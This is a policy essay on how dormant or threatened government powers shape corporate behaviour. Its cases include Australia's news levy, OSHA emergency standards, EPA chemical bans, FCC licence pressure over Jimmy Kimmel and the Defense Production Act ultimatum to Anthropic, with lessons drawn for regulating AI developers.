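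The White House called the draft bill "foreign extortion", and in June the government postponed it until after Parliament's winter break, as AdNews reported in *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*. Parliament passed it on 20 August, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026). The final charge is 2.5% of local advertising revenue and covers Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026). The tax office's *News bargaining incentive* page gives the threshold as A$250 million of Australian digital advertising revenue a year. The law took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

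Unlike a dormant power, the charge applies without a minister's decision, so platforms do not have to guess whether the government is serious. Publishers benefit whether a platform makes deals or pays the charge, because a companion law distributes the money from the charge among news businesses, as UTS (2026) explained after the vote.

QOSHE's *Labor’s news levy for tech giants is much needed* (2026), an opinion column from the week the draft was released, welcomed the draft but objected that it left the platforms with too much bargaining power. The law is too new for us to know whether Meta will return to making deals or pay the levy.

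### Why the exporters stayed and Meta left

The gas exporters could not do what Meta did, because their wells, pipelines and export plants are in Queensland and they owe gas to overseas customers under contracts that last around 20 years. In a declared shortfall, they would need the minister's permission to keep exporting. Leaving Australia would mean abandoning almost everything they had built there, so the government could threaten them with large losses.

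Gas exporters could still reduce their exposure over time. A company can't move a gas field, but it can decide not to drill the next well, and at least one exporter's board was weighing the risk of export controls when it planned production. A threat against fixed assets is strongest after the company has spent the money. If a government relies on such a threat for years, part of the effect may be lost investment, which is much harder to notice than a blocked news page.

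The exporters also had less reason to leave because the government asked so little of them. They only had to offer gas at close to the price they could get abroad, whereas Facebook had to pay for something it had been getting free. The difference in results therefore reflects the size of the demand as well as the difficulty of leaving.

### Which parts of AI can leave a country

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, are like gas plants in that they need land, planning permission and a lot of electricity, and their owners can't easily move them. A government could therefore threaten to restrict one with some confidence that it would stay in the country. But the owner could build its next data centre elsewhere, as a gas company can drill elsewhere. The owner is also often a different company from the developer whose model worries the government, and that developer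 may be able to rent computers in another country.

Access to a model is more like news on Facebook than like gas. Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet, so its developer can cut off one country and keep serving the rest. Companies have already withheld some AI products from Europe. The developer loses only its revenue and influence in that country, which limits what the government can threaten it with.

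The leading American developers would lose much more by withdrawing from the United States than from Australia, because they have their headquarters, most of their staff and many of their customers there. The same power would therefore be a much stronger threat to them if the US government held it. Withdrawing a model also hurts the people who depend on it, and a developer can use their complaints to press for concessions, as Facebook did in February 2021.

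A smaller country could copy the news charge and attach its demands to something a company wants to keep. Google sells advertising in Australia, so it could not escape a charge on that advertising by withdrawing an AI model. This would work less well against a company that sells only AI, because withdrawing its model would end both the charge and most of its business in the country. Australia has not tried either approach on AI developers, and AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) notes that the new law leaves AI platforms out.

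## Emergency workplace and chemical standards that fell out of use

Australian ministers never used their powers, so they never had to defend them in court. Two American agencies used theirs, lost in court, and then stopped using them for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, issued no emergency standards between November 1983 and June 2021. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products in 1989 and lost in court two years later. It did not try again to ban a chemical already on the market until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

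### A standard that lasts six months

OSHA's ordinary rulemaking took an average of 93 months from first formal step to final rule for 59 major standards issued between 1981 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022). OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without public comments or hearings, and the standard binds employers as soon as OSHA publishes it.

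To issue an emergency standard, OSHA must find that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. Congress did not define grave danger. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to issue within six months.

The Congressional Research Service lists nine emergency standards from the first period when the power was used. In the table, a stay is a court order that suspends a standard while a case continues.

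| Year | Subject | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Struck down |
| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Upheld for twelve, struck down for two |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
| 1976 | Diving | Stayed |
| 1977 | Benzene | Stayed |
| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | No challenge |
| 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Stay refused |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Stayed |

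Opponents challenged six of OSHA's nine emergency standards in court. Courts blocked four completely and a fifth in part, so of the six challenged, only the acrylonitrile standard survived intact. But OSHA issued six of the nine after its first defeats, so losing in court did not at first stop it from issuing more.

The 1984 defeat over asbestos differed in what the judges asked OSHA to prove. They accepted that OSHA, not the courts, should decide how grave a danger has to be, but they did not accept its evidence that 80 workers would eventually die from asbestos they breathed during the six months the standard would last. At that rate, ten years of exposure would kill about 1,600 people, but OSHA had to justify the emergency by the deaths from six months of exposure, which is hard to do for any hazard that kills slowly.

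The judges also doubted that the standard was necessary, since existing rules already required respirators. OSHA replied that it could not enforce those rules without measuring the air in each workplace. The court answered that this hardly justified using "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal".

Besides judges, OSHA faced slower rulemaking. In the 1970s it had followed five emergency standards with permanent ones within a year, but later statutes and rulings added so many steps to ordinary rulemaking that this became unrealistic. An emergency standard issued in 1990 could survive a court challenge and still lapse years before a permanent one was ready, so the power had become less worth using as well as harder to use.

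### Popcorn workers and diacetyl

In 2006 OSHA considered a petition from two unions for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring used in microwave popcorn. Government researchers had linked its vapour to a severe lung disease in factory workers. OSHA later told Congress's auditors that it might have been able to show grave danger. But by then food companies were reducing or removing diacetyl, which made it harder to argue that an emergency standard was necessary.

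The companies had therefore weakened the legal case for using the power by acting before OSHA did. They probably did not act out of fear of OSHA, which had not issued an emergency standard for more than twenty years. Sick workers had begun to win large jury verdicts against flavouring makers and newspapers were writing about "popcorn lung", and both pressures would have existed without the power.

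### The return in 2021

OSHA revived the power during the COVID-19 pandemic, first with a standard for health care employers in June 2021. It withdrew nearly all of that standard in December because six months had passed and no permanent standard was ready.

The second, in November, required employers with at least 100 workers to have those workers vaccinated or tested weekly. Twenty-seven states and many employers sued. A federal appeals court stayed the standard the next day, another lifted the stay in December, and on 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court stayed the standard again in *NFIB v. OSHA*. OSHA withdrew the standard twelve days later.

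The justices concluded, six to three, that OSHA lacked the authority to issue the standard. They called it a "blunt instrument" and said that COVID-19 was not an occupational hazard in most workplaces, according to the National Law Review's *Split Decision*. JD Supra quotes them as saying that OSHA "has never before imposed such a mandate", which would have affected over 84 million workers. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the justices began their opinion by noting that OSHA had rarely issued emergency standards and that courts had seldom upheld them.

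The agency's long disuse of the power thus became part of the argument against the agency. If a regulator saves a power for a true emergency, judges may treat the lack of precedents as a sign that the power never extended that far. But the vaccine standard was also exceptionally broad, and courts might have been more likely to uphold a narrow standard for a factory chemical, even after 38 years of disuse.

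Employers' reactions to the ruling give some evidence of the standard's effect. Starbucks announced a vaccine-or-test rule in early January 2022 and dropped it within a week of the ruling. General Electric suspended its own rule the day after the ruling. Both companies were evidently responding to an order that was in force. United Airlines kept its vaccination requirement, which it had adopted for its own reasons in August 2021, before President Biden announced the OSHA standard.

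OSHA still has this power. Balser (2024) explains in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* that the Supreme Court declined in 2024 to hear a claim that Congress had given OSHA too much authority. But Balser adds that courts may re-examine agencies' powers after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

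### The asbestos ban of 1989

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA reviewed new chemicals before they went on sale, but tens of thousands of chemicals already in use could stay in use without testing unless EPA showed under section 6 that one posed an "unreasonable risk". EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would deal with the risk.

EPA gave its first formal notice on asbestos in 1979. Ten years later, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989) prohibited nearly all asbestos products in stages. Nakayama (1992) noted that this was the first time the agency had used section 6 to ban a material across several industries.

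In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule. According to Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), the judges found two main faults. EPA had left many of the health benefits out of its calculations and then relied on them to justify the cost. It had also compared a ban only with doing nothing, when the law required it to show that milder measures, such as warning labels, would not be enough. The court left in place a ban on uses of asbestos that had already ended.

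In the first forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA restricted only five substances or groups of substances under section 6. These included asbestos and PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals that Congress itself had ordered off the market.

### Did the judges stop EPA, or did EPA give up?

Many people concluded from the ruling that section 6 was unusable. Ten years of work and a 45,000-page record had not been enough to justify a ban on asbestos, so trying to ban any other chemical did not seem worthwhile. NR&E (2026), an environmental law journal, still describes the decision as having effectively ended EPA's efforts to ban existing chemicals.

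But Rothschild went through EPA's internal papers and interviews with former officials and found that several senior people thought the agency could fix the rule. Donald Elliott, its general counsel, believed the judges mainly wanted some evidence that EPA had considered less drastic measures and had a rational basis for rejecting them. Lynn Goldman, who later ran the chemicals office, wrote in 1994 that the ruling cast no doubt on the science. EPA asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and, when that failed, did not take it to the Supreme Court.

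EPA lacked people to write another section 6 rule. Mark Greenwood, who headed the office responsible, recalled that he was not sure he could have got anybody to work on one. Staff were demoralised, and the political appointees above them showed little interest. Linda Fisher, one of those appointees, thought companies were abandoning asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule.

In 1994, however, EPA officials told Congress's auditors that they would probably not attempt comprehensive bans again, because the ruling required a cost-benefit analysis for every use of a chemical, and a chemical could have a hundred or more uses. Most of the interviews date from much later, in 2010 and 2011, and some of the speakers were defending their own work. Charles Elkins, for example, who thought EPA could have won on appeal, had helped write the rule.

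The ruling very probably made a new ban harder to justify and discouraged the people who would have had to justify it. But Rothschild's documents suggest that the legal barrier was lower than outsiders believed, and that the agency's reluctance kept the power unused for much of the time. A company would have found this difficult to see. It should have worried about a determined administrator returning with better evidence if only the courts had stood in the way, but it could safely ignore section 6 if nobody at EPA wanted to attempt another ban, even if the next case was winnable.

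OSHA's disuse of emergency standards is harder to break down in this way because no comparable archival study is available. Its answer on diacetyl suggests that it saw a real legal difficulty, but it never tested that view in court.

### Who stopped using asbestos

American asbestos consumption peaked in 1973, before the Toxic Substances Control Act existed, and had fallen by more than two-thirds by the early 1980s, when EPA was still drafting its ban. The ban can't have caused most of that decline. Customers had learned that asbestos causes cancer, substitutes had appeared, and injured workers were filing lawsuits, which a 1973 Fifth Circuit ruling had opened the way to.

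The proposed ban may have sped up some companies' move away from asbestos. Rothschild reports that many switched to substitutes because they expected the ban to take effect. After the defeat, EPA sought voluntary agreements instead, particularly on brake pads, where good substitutes were available. It had used such agreements to remove asbestos from hair dryers in the early 1980s. A separate provision on "significant new uses," which had survived in court, also let EPA stop companies from resuming uses of asbestos they had given up.

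Some companies were still using chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in commercial use, when EPA banned it in March 2024. They used it in the equipment that makes chlorine, in gaskets for chemical plants, in oilfield brake blocks and in replacement car brakes. Thirty-three years of lawsuits, publicity and voluntary agreements had not made them stop. Presumably these companies found asbestos the most expensive to replace or had the least to fear from the public, so a credible power would have mattered most for them.

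### 3M and PFOS

Asbestos was already in decline when EPA lost its case. PFOS is a harder test because it was profitable and its market was growing. 3M used it and related chemicals in Scotchgard stain repellent and firefighting foam. In May 2000, when Section 6 had looked unusable for nine years, the company announced that it would stop making these chemicals, and it had largely done so by the end of 2002.

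EPA officials said within days that they had pressed 3M to act. The agency had an interest in taking credit, but it also had some means of pressure. Another part of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell EPA when they learn of a substantial risk, and in 1998 3M had reported finding PFOS in the blood of people who had never worked with it. EPA therefore had evidence that could alarm the public, even if it doubted it could win a ban.

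3M could also afford to stop selling the products, which brought in roughly $320 million a year, about 2% of its sales of nearly $16 billion. The chemical it was making does not break down in nature and had turned up in people's blood across the country. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFOS and similar chemicals, about 32 times the products' annual sales. 3M could not have known that figure in 2000, but fear of much smaller lawsuits would have been enough to justify stopping.

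DuPont's response makes it look even less likely that 3M withdrew out of fear of section 6. 3M had been DuPont's main supplier of PFOA, a related chemical used to make Teflon, and stopped making that too. DuPont, which faced the same agency under the same law, then opened its own PFOA plant in North Carolina in 2002. The comparison isn't perfect, because EPA was more worried about PFOS at the time and DuPont needed PFOA for one of its best-known products, but a company that took the threat of a ban seriously would have hesitated before building a new plant.

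### Eight companies and PFOA

In January 2006 EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to join a stewardship programme. Participants would cut PFOA emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and work towards eliminating both by 2015. All eight companies joined, and EPA later reported that all had met the goals.

By then DuPont's legal problems were much worse. In 2004 it had settled a class action with people whose drinking water its West Virginia plant had contaminated. In December 2005, a month before EPA's invitation, it agreed to a $16.5 million settlement of the agency's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. Those claims were based on the reporting duty, which EPA was actively enforcing, not on section 6.

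Liability and bad publicity explain DuPont's decision better than those of the other seven companies, most of which had attracted far less attention. Those seven may have joined partly because their competitors did. A manufacturer that gives up a useful chemical alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a programme covering the major producers reduces that risk. EPA could also help companies that had left a market by keeping others out of it. In 2002 it had used the provision on significant new uses to restrict any return to the PFOS chemicals that 3M was abandoning.

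EPA's pressure probably mattered in both cases, but mainly because the agency had other powers that still worked and the companies faced the prospect of lawsuits. The dormant power to ban a chemical added little. Because that power was dormant, the companies set much of the timetable and chose their own replacements. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which EPA later found to be toxic as well.

Lawsuits over PFOA and PFOS have continued after the chemicals fell out of use. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld EPA's decision to list them as hazardous substances, which exposes companies to claims for cleaning up old contamination, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *DC Circuit Affirms PFOA and PFOS Hazardous Substance Designation Under CERCLA*.

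### How state laws revived a federal power

States also regulated where EPA had not, and by the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so they often changed what they sold everywhere. After Maine restricted BPA, a chemical in some plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. AI developers face similar pressure from the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

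The chemical industry responded by asking Congress for uniform federal rules. Democrats agreed to let federal law override more state laws in return for a stronger section 6. Since 2016 EPA has had to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to prove that its restriction is the least burdensome one. EPA must also keep reviewing chemicals, and *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes a seven-year deadline for choosing them, evaluating them and managing their risks.

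Congress had thus changed the test that EPA failed in 1991 and also required the agency to keep trying to regulate. EPA started issuing bans again, but because Congress made both changes at once, it is unclear which obstacle had mattered more.

### The new rules in court

At the start of 2026, no court had yet decided a challenge to a rule made through the new process, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. Since then, the Fifth Circuit, which struck down the 1989 ban, has decided two cases.

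| Substance | What EPA did | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Banned remaining uses in March 2024, some after several years | In force; court dismissed all challenges on 19 November | Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* |
| Methylene chloride, a solvent | Banned 40 of 53 uses in May 2024 | Struck down on 15 September | Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* |
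| Trichloroethylene, a solvent | Banned all uses in December 2024, with temporary exemptions | EPA postponed conditions on exempted uses again in May | AIHA's *Another Postponement for TCE Requirements* (2026) |
| Perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride | Restricted both in December 2024 | EPA plans to amend both rules | Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* |

Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reports that the judges in the methylene chloride case rejected EPA's risk assessment as arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, a stricter standard than most agencies face. Rothschild had warned three years earlier that the 2016 reform addressed the wrong problem. She argued that EPA lost in 1991 because it had not properly measured the harm from asbestos, and that changing the legal test would not correct that.

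After President Trump returned to office, but before the ruling, EPA told the court that it would not defend two parts of the rule, according to the Environmental Law Institute. One was its decision to judge the solvent's risk as a whole instead of use by use. The lawsuits over perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride are on hold while EPA reconsiders, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul*. A company that dislikes a rule may now do better by waiting for a friendlier administration than by winning in court.

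The asbestos ban survived because the court held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them, which has little to do with the ban's merits. The industry associations had given the question of harm barely two sentences in their opening brief. Olin, a chlorine producer that the ban directly affected, had dropped its own case in May. EPA considered reopening the ban in 2025 but abandoned the idea that July, so companies still using chrysotile asbestos must now replace it on the schedule set in 2024.

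## Broadcast licence threats and the legal limits on pressure

By the 1990s, companies could largely ignore OSHA's emergency standards and EPA's power to ban chemicals. By contrast, critics of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, say that fear of losing a licence changes what Americans see on television, even though the FCC has almost never taken one away because of what a station broadcast.

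### The power over licences

The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks. Disney's ABC network owns eight stations and supplies programmes to many affiliates owned by other companies, such as Nexstar and Sinclair. A licence normally lasts eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025) explains that the FCC can fine a station or revoke its licence for wilful or repeated violations. It can also consider violations of its programming rules when an owner wants to renew a licence or sell a station. But the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, and the First Amendment protects broadcasters too, though less fully than newspapers.

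One of the programming rules is the news distortion policy, which the FCC has developed in its decisions since 1969. It prohibits stations from deliberately falsifying a news report about a significant event. A complaint needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as proof of a bribe or a manager's written instructions, so showing that a report was wrong isn't enough.

Protect Democracy's *The FCC’s News Distortion Policy should be rescinded* counts eight findings against broadcasters between 1969 and 2019. According to CAFE, a legal commentary site, the FCC has never revoked a licence under the policy and has invoked it only once since 1982. In that case, the FCC sent a letter of admonishment after NBC's producers secretly fitted trucks with incendiary devices to make them catch fire on camera. Suhr's *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check* disputes the broader claim that no station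 has ever lost a licence over its news, citing owners who lost theirs for slanting coverage towards favoured candidates.

In November 2025 seven former FCC chairs and commissioners asked the agency to repeal its news distortion policy. Their petition, TechFreedom's *News Distortion Petition for Special Relief* (2025), argues that the prospect of government interference chills speech even if the FCC never takes enforcement action. Their opinion carries some weight because they once held this power. But the eight findings in fifty years are also consistent with stations rarely faking the news.

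### Kimmel's suspension and return

On Monday 15 September 2025, the ABC late-night comedy host Jimmy Kimmel wrongly implied that the suspect in the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was closely aligned with President Trump's supporters, according to The Desk (2025). On Wednesday the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told a podcaster, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and said that companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. He also encouraged local stations to "push back" against Disney's programming, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

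Within hours, Nexstar announced that its roughly thirty ABC affiliates would stop showing the programme that night. It called Kimmel's remarks "offensive and insensitive", according to Fortune (2025). ABC then suspended the show indefinitely, and Sinclair also took it off its stations.

Over the weekend, lawmakers and conservative organisations including the Cato Institute and the *National Review* condemned Carr's comments, according to Communications Daily's *Disney to Bring Back Kimmel; Carr Denies Role in Show's Suspension* (2025). Some viewers cancelled their subscriptions to Disney's streaming services. ABC lifted the suspension on 22 September, and Kimmel returned the next day. Nexstar and Sinclair kept the show off their stations until 26 September.

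### Was it the licence threat?

In *How Brendan Carr, the attack-dog FCC chair, helped take down Jimmy Kimmel*, Stelter credits Carr with getting the result "with words, not actions". The timing supports this, because the companies acted within hours of Carr's interview and two days after the monologue. But Kimmel was preparing to record Wednesday's show, so ABC had to decide that day whatever Carr said.

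Everyone involved denied that Carr had forced the decision. Nexstar said its senior executives had made it "unilaterally", according to TheWrap's *Nexstar Says FCC Had No Sway in Decision*. Carr told the Senate in December that the companies had acted "on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Chairman Carr Defends Jimmy Kimmel Remarks to Congress* (2025).

ABC's account is more interesting because ABC later sued the FCC, and admitting that Carr had frightened it into suspending Kimmel would have helped its case. But ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the suspension as an exercise of "editorial judgment", while pointing out that it came hours after Carr spoke. This isn't strong evidence that the threat had no effect, because a network also has reason not to tell its viewers and journalists that it gave in.

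Nexstar had a more immediate reason to please Carr than protecting its licences. It wanted to buy a rival, Tegna, for about $6 billion and needed the FCC's approval, as Media Confidential (2025) noted. The purchase would take Nexstar over a federal limit on the share of households that one owner's stations can reach, so it also needed the FCC to relax or waive that limit.

The FCC regularly rules on mergers, so its power over them is not dormant. That power is also much easier to use against a company than licence revocation, for which the FCC would have to hold a hearing, defend its decision in court and face the public's anger. It can hurt a company with a pending merger by delaying a decision. Suppose the merger was worth $500 million to Nexstar, and ignoring Carr would have made approval 2 percentage points less likely. Ignoring him would then have cost Nexstar $10 million on average,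 and it would have dropped the show if doing so cost less.

Other mergers suggest that this kind of pressure works. According to ABC, the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier and Charter's purchase of parts of Cox only after obtaining concessions on diversity programmes.

Nexstar and Sinclair may also have been responding to their audiences. A commentator in the Washington Examiner's *Kimmel suspension showcases ‘enormous influence’ of Sinclair and Nexstar* said the two companies understand that they serve conservative-leaning communities. But both companies restored the show nine days later, when those communities were still conservative-leaning and Nexstar's merger was still pending, so neither the audiences nor the merger explains the whole episode. Perhaps Nexstar judged that a short suspension had satisfied Carr, or that a longer one would damage its relationship with ABC.

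Once Nexstar acted, ABC had its own commercial reason to act, because it was about to lose a large part of the show's audience. Carr's pressure may therefore have reached ABC mainly through its affiliates. His warning probably affected when the companies acted, but there is little evidence that they feared losing a licence. The pending merger better explains Nexstar's decision.

### The FCC calls in ABC's licences

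The FCC went beyond warnings in April 2026. On 27 April, President Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the First Lady. The next day, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply within 30 days to renew licences that were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. Carr said that the FCC had probably not ordered early renewals for 50 or 60 years, and added, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

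The FCC gave a different reason for the order in its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026). It said it had been investigating since March 2025 whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated against employees, and that Disney's answers were inadequate. It also said Carr's remark about being taken seriously referred to this investigation, which began six months before Kimmel talked about Kirk.

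ABC did not fire Kimmel. But according to its complaint, which it filed in August, it had given way on smaller matters.

| Pressure on ABC | What ABC did |
|---|---|
| Carr's warning about Kimmel, September 2025 | Suspended the show for less than a week |
| FCC inquiry into a Senate candidate's appearance on the talk show *The View*, February 2026 | Had no candidates on the show from then until it sued, and left out some clips |
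| Trump's demand that it fire Kimmel, April 2026 | Kept Kimmel |
| White House request to broadcast a presidential address, July 2026 | Did not broadcast it, but streamed it online, which it would not ordinarily have done |

ABC had to show that the FCC had harmed it, so it had an incentive to emphasise these changes. The FCC called the effects on ABC's speech minimal and self-inflicted. Still, the compliance condition predicts this pattern. Firing a star would have been expensive and very public, but a network loses little by leaving out a guest, and few viewers notice. If other firms behave the same way, a threat can fail at its main aim and still change many small decisions that outsiders never hear about.

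On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the early review, writing that "this is not a close case" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026). She found that the review alone could deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness from speaking because the possible penalty was "existential", according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026).

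Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, called the agency "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" and urged other broadcasters to resist (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). Two days after the ruling, Carr said the FCC would "continue" its action against ABC (DailyFoxNews, *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC*, 2026).

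The ruling probably makes the licence threat less credible, but few broadcasters can fight as ABC did. ABC's owner, Disney, had revenue of $94 billion in its 2025 financial year. ABC cites KCBS, a California radio station, as an example of how the FCC's threats have chilled others in the industry. KCBS demoted an anchor and cut back its political programming after the FCC investigated the station's reports on immigration agents.

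### When a threat breaks the law

In cases about jawboning, the Supreme Court has tried to separate lawful persuasion from unlawful coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books and did not challenge the commission, but four publishers sued. The court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

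*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved a regulator with real powers over the firms concerned. The National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To decide whether a statement is a threat, courts consider the official's powers, the words used and how the recipient reacted. In 2025 an appeals court still held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

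A month after *Vullo*, the court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The justices held, six to three, that the states and users lacked standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to seek an injunction. They sent the case back without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure. The users could not show that officials had caused particular restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more.

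To win in *Murthy*, the users would have had to show what the platforms would have done without government pressure, which the platforms' managers were best placed to know. Dormant powers are hard to study for the same reason.

### No order, no appeal

In September 2025 the FCC issued no order, finding or case about Kimmel's monologue, so Nexstar and ABC had no decision to appeal. Both said the choice to take Kimmel off air had been theirs, which would have undermined any claim of coercion. Kimmel could have sued, but he would have had to prove that ABC would have kept him on air if Carr had said nothing.

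The April 2026 order was easier to challenge because it had a date and a stated reason, which a judge could compare with what Trump and Carr had said. The FCC argued that ABC had to wait for a final decision and that Carr's statements could not count as retaliation. AliKhan let the case proceed, but she refused to bar future threats, "formal or informal", because ABC had not specified what they might be. An official who wants to avoid the courts is therefore safer making a vague threat than issuing an order.

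These cases also protect only speech. They would help an AI developer if officials punished it for its opinions, and Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling against the federal government in 2026. If officials pressed a developer to delay a model for safety tests, the developer would find it harder to argue that they were suppressing its speech. Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction frontier AI companies has few clear limits. If a developer agrees to a delay, as OpenAI did when it staggered a release in 2026, a court may have nothing to examine.

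Wu's defence of agency threats in fast-changing industries gives Carr little support, because the government has licensed broadcasters for about a century. The defence is stronger for frontier AI, because a rule that took as long to write as OSHA's major standards would come too late for a particular model. Officials can withdraw a threat as soon as they learn it was mistaken, and a firm can suggest a better remedy.

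But a formal rule comes with public notice, a chance to comment, written reasons and court review. Agencies can avoid all of these by making a threat instead, which is Brito's main objection. Without written reasons, other firms must guess what the agency wants, and the public can't tell whether the regulator asked for a sensible precaution or a political favour.

Officials can give reasons without waiting years for a rule, as the FDA does in the written notice it must send before ordering a food recall.

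## The Defense Production Act and the ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, three days to accept new contract terms and named two powers he might use if it refused. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the government had already used to make AI developers hand over information. The ultimatum was more specific than the FCC chairman's warning to broadcasters about Jimmy Kimmel, in which he did not say which power he would use or when.

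### What the Act lets a president do

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. One is the priority order, which lets the government go ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Officials regularly use these orders in defence procurement, so this power is not dormant.

The other power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that officials have barely used the allocation power since.

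According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before issuing an order the president must himself deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material it covers is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause hardship. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Title VII of the Act separately lets the government demand information from companies.

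Even invoking the Act may change little. On 27 March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, President Trump told his health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept and prioritise a contract for them. By then GM was already working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, for production. The order may have sped up the contract talks or helped GM get parts. In April the government signed a $489 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators.

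### A law with an expiry date

Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps extending it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. It also counts at least two lapses in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

Congress has recently extended the Act for months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next stopgap funding bill moved it again, to 11 December, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed that bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

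Government funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that Congress had not passed another stopgap. On 5 December 2026, the powers to give priority orders and demand information had six days left. An extension is likely, since Congress has granted so many, but last year's lapse shows that it is not automatic.

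A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president use Title I only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth's ultimatum. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the new condition would be more likely to delay a determined president than to stop one.

### Compulsory reports on large training runs

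President Biden was the first to use the Act on AI developers. His executive order of October 2023 used the Act's power to demand information, telling the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. The companies had to describe their training plans and safety test results. They also had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them.

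The department began collecting this information by late January 2024 but did not publish it. The Act lets companies request confidential treatment, so outsiders cannot tell which developers filed reports or whether officials learned anything new.

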